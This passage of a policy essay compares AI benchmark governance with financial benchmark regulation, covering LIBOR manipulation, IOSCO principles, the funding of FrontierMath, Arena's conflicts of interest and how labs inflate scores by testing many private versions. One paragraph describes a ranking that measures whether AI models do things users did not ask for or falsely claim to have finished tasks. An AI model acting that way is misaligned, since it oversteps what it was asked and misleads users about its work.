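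Gandhi and colleagues also tested for the two motives that investigators found at Barclays. They found strong evidence that banks adjusted their quotes to profit from their contracts, but found evidence that banks did so to look creditworthy only in times of financial distress. They suggest this is partly because flattering quotes work only if a bank uses them rarely, since investors otherwise learn to allow for them.

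This matters for AI because a lab mostly wants its model to look good, which is the motive with the weaker evidence in finance. Labs publish flattering scores at nearly every launch, so buyers should learn to discount them, which may reduce the gain from exaggerating. But a buyer who takes the same five points off every lab's score still can't tell which lab exaggerated most, and penalises the lab that reported honestly, which gives it a reason to exaggerate too.

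### What the reviews of the IOSCO principles found

IOSCO followed up its principles with a series of reviews. IOSCO (2014) reported that the administrators of LIBOR, Euribor and Tibor, Tokyo's equivalent rate, had made significant progress on most of the principles, and that this had "undoubtedly" improved the benchmarks. By February 2016 the three had carried out most of its recommendations on governance, transparency and accountability. For instance, they had improved their conflict-of-interest policies and internal oversight. But IOSCO (2016) found that their work on anchoring the rates in real transactions was mostly still in planning and consultation. EMMI (2016), the administrator of Euribor, acknowledged that it had not yet fully implemented the principles on design, data sufficiency and transparency.

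It was evidently easier to set up committees and policies than to get better data. An AI benchmark could similarly gain an oversight board and a conflict-of-interest policy while its tasks were still faulty.

The 4 p.m. currency fix made faster progress. In May 2014 its administrator fully met only two of the nineteen principles, those on periodic review and cooperation with regulators. By September 2016 it had adopted most of IOSCO's recommendations, and an oversight committee was meeting roughly every month. However, IOSCO (2017) again relied on the administrator's own answers and documents. It also noted that, for some restricted currencies, a single source could satisfy the administrator's definition of an "active market", and it accepted this where the administrator had no alternative.

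IOSCO looked at the wider industry in February 2015 and found widespread efforts to apply the principles, but thought it too early to decide what else to do, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO reports on review of implementation of principles for financial benchmarks* (2015).

All of these reviews checked whether administrators had adopted the recommended procedures. None of them measured whether there was less manipulation.

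### What happened to the benchmarks themselves

A British reform came closer to testing that. In April 2015 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the successor to the FSA, brought seven more benchmarks under binding rules. Administrators had to set up oversight committees, keep records of their data and look out for suspicious activity, much as IOSCO recommends. Three FCA economists then interviewed 38 firms and studied trading data to see what had changed (Ysusi, Pirrone and Suntheim, 2018, *The impact of bringing additional benchmarks into the regulatory and supervisory regime*).

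Most of the firms believed the benchmarks had become harder to manipulate. They mainly credited the new data checks and the oversight committees, though some thought fines and changes to the calculation method had mattered more.

The trading data do not settle the disagreement. In the market for interest rate swaps, the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed by 11% to 14%, and the cost of buying and then selling fell by 11%. But on the day the FCA's rules took effect, the benchmark's administrator also stopped asking a panel of banks for figures and began using live quotes from trading platforms. *Benchmark regulation and market quality*, by Aquilina, Ibikunle and colleagues, compared swaps that had a regulated benchmark with swaps that had none. Trading became easier in both groups, but more so where there was a benchmark. A general improvement in the market is therefore an unlikely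 explanation, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the rules from that of the new method.

The changes to the currency fix came at different times. Newspapers reported collusion among dealers in June 2013, the administrator lengthened the calculation window from one minute to five in February 2015, and the FCA's rules followed in April. Ysusi and colleagues concluded that the rules themselves had a negligible effect, because the earlier events had already had the largest impact. In their simulations, the longer window made the fix about twice as resistant to stray trades, an effect they considered too small to matter economically. But for the two currency pairs reported, the longer window also increased the gap between the fix and the average price during the window seven- to tenfold, so dealers who had promised clients the fix found it harder to match.

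Ysusi and colleagues state that the firms already complied with the IOSCO principles when the FCA's rules arrived. If so, "negligible" describes only what binding law added to the principles, which might have had their effect earlier. Yet IOSCO's reviewers found gaps at the currency fix in September 2016. The principles were only partly in place before the FCA acted, which leaves no clean way to measure their effect.

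Evidence from LIBOR suggests that fear of punishment deterred banks from skewing their quotes. Gandhi and colleagues studied banks' daily quotes for twelve of the most important rates from 2001 to 2012. Banks did not disclose how much they would gain if LIBOR rose, so the researchers estimated this from how each bank's share price moved with the rate. Until the end of 2010, banks that stood to gain from a higher rate quoted higher figures in the following month. This pattern was stronger at the five banks that regulators later punished most severely. After 2010, it disappeared at punished and unpunished banks alike.

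Nobody had yet changed the way LIBOR was run. The BBA remained the administrator until 2013, the year IOSCO published its principles. But regulators were now investigating in earnest, and nine banks eventually paid close to $9 billion. Share prices are a noisy guide to a bank's contracts, and the study has only two years of data from after the break. Still, the timing rules out the IOSCO principles as the cause. The BBA had always forbidden self-interested quotes but had no effective way to enforce the ban.

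Honest quotes could not make up for the shortage of actual loans behind LIBOR, and regulators eventually replaced it. In the United States they chose a rate calculated from actual overnight loans secured by government debt. The new rate doesn't require a panel of banks to estimate anything, so LIBOR's later history can't show what the principles would have achieved on their own.

Manipulation also continued elsewhere. The CFTC found that the commodities trader Trafigura manipulated a fuel oil benchmark throughout February 2017. It also ordered Glencore, another commodities trader, to pay $1.186 billion for misconduct that included manipulating, or trying to manipulate, four American oil benchmarks (CFTC, 2022). That conduct began in 2007 and continued until 2018, five years after the principles were published. Both companies traded the oil whose price the benchmarks measured, and an administrator's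 internal controls have limited power over outside traders.

The financial reforms probably worked as a package of investigations, fines, better data and better governance. A voluntary code for AI benchmarks, without penalties, would copy the part of that package with the least evidence that it works on its own.

The package also had drawbacks that an AI version might share. Setting up an oversight committee cost administrators between about £117,000 and £1.57 million, and few university groups that run AI benchmarks could afford even the lower figure. In thinly traded markets, some participants became more cautious because they feared a regulator would mistake an innocent revision for manipulation. Labs asked to open their records might react the same way.

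### A bonus for a high score

An obvious objection to the comparison is that no loan or swap pays out according to an AI score. Part of the answer is that in the LIBOR scandal, Barclays' managers wanted lower quotes only to protect the bank's reputation. People will distort a published number to look good, whether or not a contract depends on it.

Such a contract would also be easy to create. Suppose a government department pays a lab £5 million a year for a coding assistant, plus a £500,000 bonus if the model scores at least 80% on a named benchmark of 500 tasks. If the model solves 395 tasks on average, or 79%, solving five more would earn the lab the bonus.

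Results vary a little from one run to the next. Say that any single run has a 30% chance of reaching 80%. If the contract lets the lab run the test five times and report the best result, its chance of earning the bonus is

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 83%

The lab has not changed the model or reported a false figure.

Now suppose the administrator finds ten faulty tasks, all of which the model had always failed, and removes them. The model still solves 395 tasks, but out of 490, so its score rises to 80.6% and the department owes the bonus because of the correction.

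To avoid a dispute, the two sides would have to agree on who runs the model, with which harness, how many runs count, and what happens if the administrator changes or abandons the benchmark. IOSCO asked administrators to settle similar questions for loans. The score in this contract serves the same function as a financial benchmark, even if no securities regulator would call it one.

A loan payment changes with every hundredth of a percentage point in the benchmark rate, while the bonus depends on a single threshold of 80%. The temptation to inflate the score is therefore greatest for a lab just below 80% and almost absent for one at 60%. Unlike the borrower, the department can also write a private test from its own code and pay the bonus based on that. A buyer with the staff to do so may have little need for a well-governed public benchmark.

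### Many benchmarks instead of one

LIBOR was dangerous partly because so many people used it. In *How Benchmark Competition Would Benefit Financial Markets* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020), the legal scholar Sue Guan argues that a dominant benchmark tempts people to manipulate it, since a tiny change moves vast sums, and that users stay with it because everyone else does. She would prefer several competing benchmarks. If somebody compromised the Dow Jones share index, for example, investors could switch to the S&P 500 at fairly low cost.

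AI already has this variety, so on Guan's reasoning it should need IOSCO's rules less than finance did. But her argument works best when the people who rely on a benchmark also choose it, and at a product launch the lab makes that choice. Each additional benchmark then gives the lab another chance to find one on which its model does well. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) warns that labs can create "an illusion of across-the-board prowess" by reporting only favourable results.

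There may also be less variety than there seems to be. One study that Eriksson and colleagues cite found that researchers in most fields were concentrating on fewer and fewer datasets. And having many other benchmarks available doesn't protect a contract or safety policy that names only one.

### The lab's own product

Until 1998, LIBOR banks estimated what other banks would pay to borrow, so they were more or less reporting on a market. From 1999, as Gandhi and colleagues explain, each bank estimated its own borrowing cost, much as an AI lab reports on a model it made. A low figure made the bank look safe, just as a high coding score makes a model look capable.

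A deeper difference does make the comparison fail. A bank could lie about its borrowing cost but could not easily change what lenders would charge, whereas a lab can change the model being tested. If the lab trains a model on problems very like those in the test, the model really does solve more of them, and the lab can report the score truthfully. An investigator who compared a bank's quote with its loans might find a discrepancy, but every number in a lab's records could be correct even if the score was misleading.

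The IOSCO principles may make sense even for a benchmark that doesn't measure a price. IOSCO has already assessed environmental and social indices against them, and these indices rest partly on information other than prices, according to Linklaters' *IOSCO issues final report on ESG indices as benchmarks*.

### Speed and secrecy

The difficulty in treating an AI score like a financial benchmark is saturation, because a test stops distinguishing between models once they all score near its maximum. Rapid improvement in the models is no obstacle in principle, even when they improve a great deal between meetings of an oversight committee, since financial benchmarks already measure interest rates that change every day.

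LIBOR also became outdated, as banks gave up the kind of lending it measured, and IOSCO's principle on periodic review covers that situation. But IOSCO's timetable doesn't suit AI benchmarks. More than two years passed between its first and second assessments of the currency fix. An AI benchmark on which scores rise as fast as they did on SWE-Bench Pro could go from promising to useless before its first annual audit.

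Secrecy causes a more direct conflict, because IOSCO wants administrators to publish their methods and explain each figure, while an AI administrator has to hide its tasks. The conflict is limited because IOSCO already lets administrators withhold proprietary information, and an AI administrator can publish how it writes, selects and grades the tasks without revealing them. Users then have to trust that the hidden tasks fit the description, so someone independent needs to check them.

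### Credit ratings, audits and examinations

Benchmark regulation is only one of the models that AI could borrow, and for several problems another fits better.

A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for it. An outside evaluator that judges whether a model is safe to release is in much the same position, especially if the lab is its customer. Rules for rating agencies cover who pays, who speaks to the analysts, and whether a client can shop around for a more favorable opinion. They are less relevant to a public leaderboard, which applies one scoring rule to everybody. Wohnig and colleagues cite Moody's, one of the largest agencies, as an example of credible oversight, which is generous given the high ratings such agencies gave mortgage securities before the financial crisis.

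A financial auditor checks figures that a company has prepared. The closest match in AI is a score that a lab produces in-house and publishes when it launches a model. An auditor could check that the lab used the harness it described and look for unreported runs. But the audit would pass an accurately reported score even if the test was worthless. To detect contamination, the auditor would also need to see the model's training data, which labs guard closely.

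School examinations are a better guide than financial benchmarks for dealing with contamination. Wohnig and colleagues point out that AI tests lack the invigilators, identity checks and appeals that students take for granted. They propose keeping questions secret until the test begins, running every model in the same sealed environment, and replacing a fixed share of the questions each round. Proven leaks would lead to disqualification. In their prototype, PeerBench, a network of reviewers writes and checks the questions.

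The comparison with examinations has limits as well. A student sits an exam once, whereas a lab can enter several versions of a model and promote the one that does best. Examination rules also tend to be written for an impartial exam board, but the organisers of an AI benchmark may not be impartial. Wohnig and colleagues observe that the organisers of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, kept only questions that a chosen group of five models had failed. Those five therefore started at a disadvantage against any newcomer. Wohnig and colleagues also note that the owners of private tests control access, updates and scoring.

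Benchmark regulation has more to offer than the alternatives when the problem lies with the administrator. An examination can be secure while its owner sells a competing product, changes the weights without warning or stops publishing results that buyers still use. IOSCO wrote its rules for organisations with that kind of control over a number other people depend on.

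## Who runs a benchmark, and what independence means

Judging an administrator's independence requires knowing who the administrator is. LIBOR's was easy to identify because the British Bankers' Association was in charge, even though another company calculated the rate. The administrator of an AI score can be harder to identify, because one organisation may have written the test, another run it, and a third put the result on a leaderboard.

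### One body that answers for the number

Under Principle 1, the administrator is responsible not only for the methodology, calculation and publication, but also for explaining its important decisions, planning for problems such as missing data, and setting up the body that oversees all this. The administrator may hire outsiders for some of the work, but under Principle 2 it should then put their duties in writing, check that they carry them out, tell users who they are, and plan for one of them failing.

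Some AI benchmark administrators could accept these duties without changes. Artificial Analysis builds its coding agent index from three tests that other organisations wrote. Under Principle 1, it would be responsible for faults in those tests too, because it chose them.

It is harder to say who runs a benchmark that anyone can download. When a lab runs the test on its own model and announces the score, it controls the calculation and publication, while the people who wrote the test control only the design. Holding the designers responsible for every run would make them answer for work they never saw.

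Under a more workable rule, the designers would be responsible for the tasks and the scoring rule, and would say which published scores they had checked. Whoever published a score would be responsible for how they ran the model. This rule is weaker than Principle 1 because a buyer who doubted a score might have to pursue two organisations that blame each other.

### Conflicts, pay and oversight

An administrator has a conflict of interest if it stands to gain from a particular result, even if it never acts on that incentive. Under Principle 3, administrators should therefore look for conflicts in advance, including those arising from staff members' personal connections and the company's other business. They should also disclose conflicts and control what people in conflicting roles tell each other.

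A lab that grades its own model, as OpenAI has done with SWE-bench Verified, has trouble meeting IOSCO's rule that staff pay should not depend on the benchmark's level. Even if the lab pays no bonuses for high scores, its employees often own shares in it.

The pay rule does not cover an evaluator whose customers are labs. If a lab pays for each test, the evaluator earns the same whether the score is high or low, so its pay doesn't depend on the level of the benchmark. But the evaluator earns more if the lab comes back. For AI, the rule would also need to prevent the people who produce a ranking from earning more when a lab in that ranking buys more.

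A small administrator can meet Principle 5 without an oversight committee if it explains what it does instead. If its owners, or other business that it or they conduct, create a conflict of interest, it needs an independent body with balanced membership. That body reviews the methodology and any changes to it, follows up on audits, and checks how the administrator uses its judgment. The administrator should publish how it selects the members and what conflicts they have declared.

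For an AI leaderboard, a balanced body might include labs, companies that buy AI tools, and academic researchers. Members from labs could not see a held-out set, so they would have to judge it from descriptions and statistics.

### Four kinds of independence

An evaluator that calls itself independent may mean that no lab owns it, that no lab funds it, that no lab can see its questions, or that it does no business with labs. One of these can be true without the others.

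An owner has the most direct power, because it can replace the managers or close the benchmark. A funder can attach conditions to its money and decide whether to pay for the next project. An evaluator may also depend on labs commercially, because it sells to them or needs them to supply the models it tests.

Access to the test items differs from other threats to independence because it can spoil a score even if the administrator is honest. Finance has no real equivalent. The banks on the LIBOR panel knew what question they would face every morning, and this did no harm. IOSCO's confidentiality rule protects the data that submitters hand over, but an AI administrator has to keep the test itself from the companies whose models it scores.

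### FrontierMath

Epoch AI announced FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, in November 2024. Many of them would take a specialist hours or days, and a model gets a point only for a correct final answer. According to Our World in Data, only 12 problems are public, mainly to show researchers how the testing works.

The November announcement did not mention that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any model on them and publish the results, but could not give the problems to anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.

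Epoch also needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the lab's involvement. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only in time for OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model on December 20. OpenAI reported that o3 had solved just over 25% of FrontierMath, where earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch then named OpenAI as the funder but did not say who owned the problems or who could see the answers. It disclosed those facts in January 2025, after a post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, drew attention to the arrangement.

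Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known these details either, so any who did not want to help an AI lab had no chance to refuse. Epoch could not blame the contract for this, because the contract allowed it to tell them that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

OpenAI could see the problems and their solutions, except for a holdout set of 50 problems that Epoch was preparing. OpenAI would receive the questions in that set but not the solutions. The set was still unfinished in January, so it could not be used to check the December score. It also protects less than a fully secret set, because a lab with the questions could hire mathematicians to solve them or train on similar problems.

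In the forum discussion, Epoch's side said it had "a verbal agreement" that OpenAI would not train on the material. OpenAI also denied using FrontierMath to guide o3's development. One reader advised, "Get that agreement in writing", which Principle 2 also recommends. A written promise would still have been hard to enforce, because Epoch could not inspect OpenAI's training data.

When OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025, Epoch ran its own test and got a score of about 10%. The gap between that score and OpenAI's 25% is poor evidence of cheating. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, allowed it much more computation, and used a smaller, older selection of the problems. Epoch's test also consisted largely of problems whose solutions OpenAI could see, so if o3 had memorised those solutions, it should have done well on them.

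The more informative comparison is between the 250 problems whose solutions OpenAI had and the 50 whose solutions it didn't have. A model that had learned the answers would do better on the 250. Suppose, though, that a model has seen no answers and can solve 25% of problems of either kind. Its two scores will still differ by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.25 × 0.75 × (1/250 + 1/50)) ≈ 6.7 percentage points

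A gap of less than about 13 points, or two standard errors, could plausibly be luck. So a holdout of 50 could expose wholesale memorisation, but a lab that gained five points from leaked answers would probably go undetected.

Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and to tell the public from the start. It kept the funding, and OpenAI had already commissioned another set of even harder problems. The disclosure has at least reached some users of the figures. Our World in Data, for example, tells its readers that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and that its GPT models are among those tested.

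Models have improved since the argument over o3, and had reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026, according to the writer Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). At that level the standard error in the comparison above falls to 3.7 points, so the holdout would detect leaks better, but the benchmark would have little room left to measure further improvement.

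### Arena

One lab paid for the FrontierMath test. Arena, formerly called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, sells its services to many of the labs it ranks.

Arena began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a request, two unnamed models respond, and the visitor votes for the better response. The votes produce a ranking that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite when they launch models, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026).

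In Latent Space's podcast interview *LMArena's $1.7B Vision* (2026), the chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, described how the project became a company. An investor at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz found the founders at Berkeley, gave them grants, set up a legal entity for them and served as its first chief executive before they had committed to starting a business. They considered remaining an academic project or becoming a nonprofit, but decided neither would bring in enough money. Running the site is expensive because Arena pays for every response visitors receive.

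Arena launched AI Evaluations in September 2025, a paid service that gives labs and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's visitors. In January 2026 it raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026). Its annualized revenue grew from about $30 million at that time to more than $100 million by June. In October, investors put in another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026).

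Annualized revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so $100 million means about $8.3 million a month. Arena's customers pay for what they use, and Angelopoulos acknowledged that the revenue is therefore not recurring in the usual sense. This makes Arena more dependent on its customers' goodwill than a company with long subscriptions, since an unhappy lab can cut its spending immediately.

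TechCrunch's *The PhD students who became the judges of the AI industry* raises the question of whether Arena has a conflict of interest because it takes money from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It clearly does by IOSCO's standard, so what remains is how Arena manages the conflict.

Arena responds that it keeps the public leaderboard separate from the paid service. When it launched the service, it committed in LMArena's *New Product* to evaluate every model by the same method "regardless of any commercial interest", reserve a sizable share of its testing for public and open-source models, keep publishing important datasets and research, and offer flexible prices to nonprofits and developers of open models. In the Latent Space interview, Angelopoulos described the leaderboard as a kind of charity that the business supports, and said that a lab cannot pay to add or remove a model.

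Outsiders can check some of this. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the leaderboard's policy, commits the company to publishing its ranking code, some of its data and a log of changes to the method. It also bars a lab from halting a public model's test once it has begun, so a lab can't withdraw when the early votes look bad. Models that a lab has not yet released come under different rules, which have caused a separate dispute. Because Arena publishes only a fraction of its votes, outsiders can confirm that the code turns those votes into a sensible ranking but can't recalculate the full leaderboard.

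Arena's policy has no rules on conflicts of interest and names no outside body to review Arena's decisions, which can matter a good deal to a lab. In April 2026, the policy admitted models "generally available to the public". By October it required them to be available to the "global public", which could exclude a model that a lab offers in only one country. There may be good reasons for the change, but under Principle 5 an independent body would have examined them, because Arena sells to companies that the change might help or hurt.

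Arena has a strong reason to stay honest, since labs pay for its analyses partly because people trust its votes. Credit rating agencies relied on the same argument before the financial crisis. The argument works best when an evaluator has so many customers that it can risk offending any one of them, but there are only a few large AI labs. Arena has not published how much of its revenue comes from them. If five labs supplied half of its revenue, each would pay an average of $10 million a year.

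Angelopoulos told The Next Web's sources that Arena competes "for the same dollar" as companies that supply human feedback for training models. A lab can therefore use Arena's paid service to help improve a model that Arena later ranks. Accountants face a similar conflict of interest when they sell consulting to a company whose books they audit. Arena also buys access to models from the labs, at what Angelopoulos called standard enterprise discounts.

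None of the investors Arena has named is a leading lab, but some of them have money in labs. Khosla Ventures, which co-led the October investment, was an early backer of OpenAI. Its partner in the deal, Lightspeed, led an investment in Anthropic in 2025. These connections are worth disclosing even if neither firm interferes in a ranking.

Arena has begun to rank models on safety. Its new alignment ranking measures whether a model does things the user did not ask for, attributes facts to the wrong source, or falsely claims to have finished a task. Several OpenAI models came near the top of the preliminary list, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report. Nothing suggests that money influenced the order. But Arena used the same announcement to present itself as the "neutral third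 party" the world needs, and a regulator who wanted to rely on the list would need to know how much each of those labs pays Arena.

### Evaluators with other sources of money

Like Arena, Artificial Analysis takes money from AI companies, which pay it for private tests. It mostly runs fixed tests rather than collecting votes on visitors' own requests. It also sells subscriptions to businesses, and the Latent Space host recalled its founders saying that they wanted to be the Gartner of AI, after the firm that sells technology research to businesses. The founders have said that nobody pays to appear on the public site. Artificial Analysis also tests some models through accounts that don't carry its name, so that a lab can't give it a better model than it gives everyone else.

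METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks that AI models can complete, is stricter about money. It relies on donations, and as of 2025 it had taken no payment from labs for its evaluations, although it accepted free model access and computing credits. It still needed the labs' cooperation to test models before release, and labs can attach conditions to that. METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text of its 2025 report on GPT-5. OpenAI thus had a say over the report's publication without paying for it. It had a similar say over the disclosure of its role in FrontierMath.

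Government institutes don't need a lab's money either, but governments have their own interests. Britain's AI Security Institute belongs to the department that signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 on using AI in public services. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is part of the Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. In September 2025 the center published an unfavourable evaluation of models from the Chinese lab DeepSeek. Its findings may have been right, but the department had an interest in them. IOSCO's principles offer little help here because they exclude benchmarks that national authorities run for public policy, such as inflation indices.

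| | Owner | Main source of money | What labs can see of the test | Other dealings with labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI runs it; OpenAI owns the commissioned problems | OpenAI | OpenAI: all the problems and all but 50 solutions | Further commission from OpenAI |
| Arena | Founders and venture investors | Labs and other businesses | Visitors write new requests; labs get some conversations | Buys model access from labs |
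| Artificial Analysis | Private company | Businesses, including AI companies | Public tests, but not private ones | Takes labs' advice on some settings |
| METR | Nonprofit | Donations | Some tasks are public | Free access and computing credits |
| Government institutes | The state | Taxpayers | Many tests are secret | Voluntary access; public contracts and industrial policy |

No arrangement in the table is independent in all four ways. Evaluators that take no money from labs still need access to the labs' models, and a lab could refuse access to one whose reports it disliked. Arena and Artificial Analysis, however, can test any model on public sale without asking the lab.

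### What a disclosure would contain

In November 2024, an IOSCO-style statement for FrontierMath could have disclosed in one paragraph that OpenAI paid for the problems, owned them and could see the solutions, that its promise not to train on them was oral, and that no holdout set existed yet. A December update would have added that OpenAI had calculated the o3 score itself and that Epoch had not verified it. Every contributor would have received the same information before writing a problem.

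Arena's statement would need figures that the company has not published. The most useful would be the share of revenue from the labs it ranks and the share from the largest of them. The statement would also list investors that hold stakes in labs, describe what Arena buys from labs and on what terms, and disclose whether the people who maintain the leaderboard take part in sales or earn more when sales rise. If Arena also published the date each lab became a customer, outsiders could check whether labs tend to climb the ranking after they start paying. Labs might object that this reveals their plans, but a delay of a few months would meet much of that objection, as it did when LIBOR's reformers delayed publishing individual banks' quotes.

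Disclosing a conflict of interest may not be enough, because readers often don't know how far to discount a figure from a conflicted source. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore asked volunteers to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Some advisers earned more if the estimates were too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, and the volunteers did not discount the advice enough to make up for it. An AI ranking leaves less room for exaggeration than personal advice does, since Arena's staff can't simply add points to a favoured model. But they do decide which models qualify, how often each one appears and how the code converts votes into ratings.

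Disclosing FrontierMath's sponsor would have been fair to the mathematicians and given the public reason to treat the December score with caution, but it could not have shown whether the score was sound. Checking the score required a holdout set and a test by Epoch, and preferably a contract that let Epoch name its sponsor from the first day.

Arena could go further and set up the independent oversight body that Principle 5 prescribes for an administrator with this kind of conflict. Arena could afford it, since setting up even the most expensive oversight committee in the British reforms would cost only about 2% of its annualized revenue.

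## How labs can shape their own scores

Independent oversight of an administrator does little good if labs can skew a score before the administrator sees it. In finance, IOSCO addresses this problem with extra rules for submissions, such as the quotes banks submitted for LIBOR. Applying those rules to AI requires deciding what counts as a lab's submission.

### A number, a version or access

A lab that runs a test in-house and announces the result supplies its own number, as the LIBOR banks did. It could choose which runs to report, or even make the number up.

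On Arena, the leaderboard based on visitors' votes, a lab often supplies an unreleased version of a model. The lab can't make up the votes, but it can pick the version that visitors like best and later sell a different one under a similar name. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, also lets a lab choose the system prompt for a model already on sale. The system prompt is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the visitor's request. It makes sense to treat both the version and the prompt as submissions, even though neither is a figure, because the score depends on them and the party with the most to gain selects them.

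When a tester buys access to a model on public sale, the lab makes no submission in this sense. The lab can still influence the score through training, or change the model after the test and keep the name. LMArena's older policy for the same leaderboard, the *Chatbot Arena Policy*, required a listed model to "remain static". The April 2026 policy requires only that a newly launched model stay accessible for at least 30 days.

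Like the banks that submitted LIBOR rates, labs can have reason to push their numbers up or down. They benefit from high scores on capability and safety and low scores on dangerous abilities. A lab that tries ten versions of a model could publish the best coding score and the lowest score on a test of whether the model can help someone build a weapon, even if the two scores came from different versions.

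### Twenty-seven versions before one launch

Arena turns votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula that people also use to rank players in games and sports. It gives every AI model a positive number s for its strength and assumes that

probability that A beats B = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

Arena converts the strengths to a scale like chess ratings, on which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. The method assumes that the votes behind each score are a fair sample. This assumption fails if a lab enters several versions and keeps the one with the luckiest votes.

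Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied how often labs did this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers, from January 2024 to April 2025. Eight of the thirteen authors worked for Cohere, a lab that competes on Arena, and the study grew out of Cohere's own grievance. In autumn 2024 the company entered its model Aya Expanse, noticed that Arena was showing it to visitors less often than rival models, and asked why. During that exchange it learned that some labs were testing several versions in private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* discloses all this, but Cohere's involvement is a reason to look closely at what the researchers chose to count.

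Arena hides the names of unreleased models, so Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 votes from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the anonymous models who had made them. If a model kept naming the same company, they attributed it to that company. Models can be wrong about their own origins, so the counts are approximate. Meta had 27 private versions in the run-up to its Llama 4 launch, and Google had 10. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Reka, a startup, had one, and academic labs had none. The three months fell just before a big Meta launch, so the counts don't show that Meta tests more versions than its rivals in an ordinary year.

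That launch led to public embarrassment because the Llama 4 entry on Arena's leaderboard, named "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was not the model Meta had released for download. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI, Arena said that Meta had customised the entry to appeal to human voters and "should have made it clearer". Arena published more than 2,000 of the votes, added the downloadable version so that visitors could judge it separately, and promised to tighten its policy.

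The word "Experimental" gave readers a hint, and the votes may have been genuine, but they were for a product nobody could get. The LIBOR equivalent would be a bank truthfully reporting the interest on a loan that was better secured than the one in the survey question.

Under the April 2026 policy, a lab that wants a ranking before general release must confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the released one. The policy doesn't require this confirmation for a model that a lab tests under a codename and Arena lists only after release.

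### The luck of the best score

A lab that tried 27 versions would keep its advantage even if it named the right one. To measure that advantage on the live site, Singh and colleagues entered two copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling Arena that they were the same model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

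Arena objected, correctly, that the results for the identical copies were within the expected margin of error. The standard error of the difference (the typical size of a chance gap) was about 15 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. But a lab that is allowed to keep the better result benefits from such gaps. The 38-point gap between the larger versions is a little over two standard errors, so some of it was probably real.

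The size of the advantage depends on how many versions a lab tries. Suppose that all of them are equally good and that each score is the true value plus a random error with standard error σ. On average, the highest of N scores then exceeds the truth by

excess = σ × √(1 − ρ) × E(N)

E(N) is the average of the highest of N random draws from a bell curve with a standard deviation of one. The correlation ρ measures how much of the luck the versions share. If they all answer the same 500 questions and the questions happen to suit them, their scores rise together, which doesn't help the lab choose between them. At a correlation of 0.75, the luck that differs between versions is half as large as it would be at zero correlation, since √(1 − 0.75) = 0.5, so the advantage halves too.

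| Versions tried | Excess with no shared luck | Excess with correlation 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85 σ | 0.42 σ |
| 10 | 1.54 σ | 0.77 σ |
| 27 | 2.0 σ | 1.0 σ |
| 50 | 2.25 σ | 1.12 σ |

Most of the advantage comes early. Going from one version to ten gains about twice as much as going from ten to fifty.

On Arena, different visitors vote on each version, so the random errors in the versions' scores are probably mostly independent. Against evenly matched opponents, σ is roughly 350 points divided by the square root of the number of votes, or 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in Arena's policy. A lab with 27 equally good versions could then expect its best score to be about 22 points too high. That is more than the gap between the identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, and four other models scored between those copies.

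More votes shrink the effect. Arena simulated 50 identical models with 3,000 votes each and found that the highest-scoring one gained about 11 points. The formula gives 14, so Arena's estimate is plausible.

### Why the simulation found a larger gain

Singh and colleagues ran their own simulation and reported much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. One passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 from twenty. Their gains exceed Arena's figure mainly because their simulated versions were not equally good. They drew each version's true strength at random from a range around 1,200 points, so the winner was partly lucky and partly better. Arena's technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, criticises the simulation for mixing luck with real differences in strength and for using an arbitrary range.

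E(20) is 1.87, so for the gain from twenty versions to be 50 points, the scores must have had a standard deviation of about 27 points. If voting luck had a standard deviation of 10 points, the true strengths had one of about 25, because the squares add (10² + 25² ≈ 27²). About 43 of the winner's 50 points would then come from real superiority over the average version, and 7 from luck.

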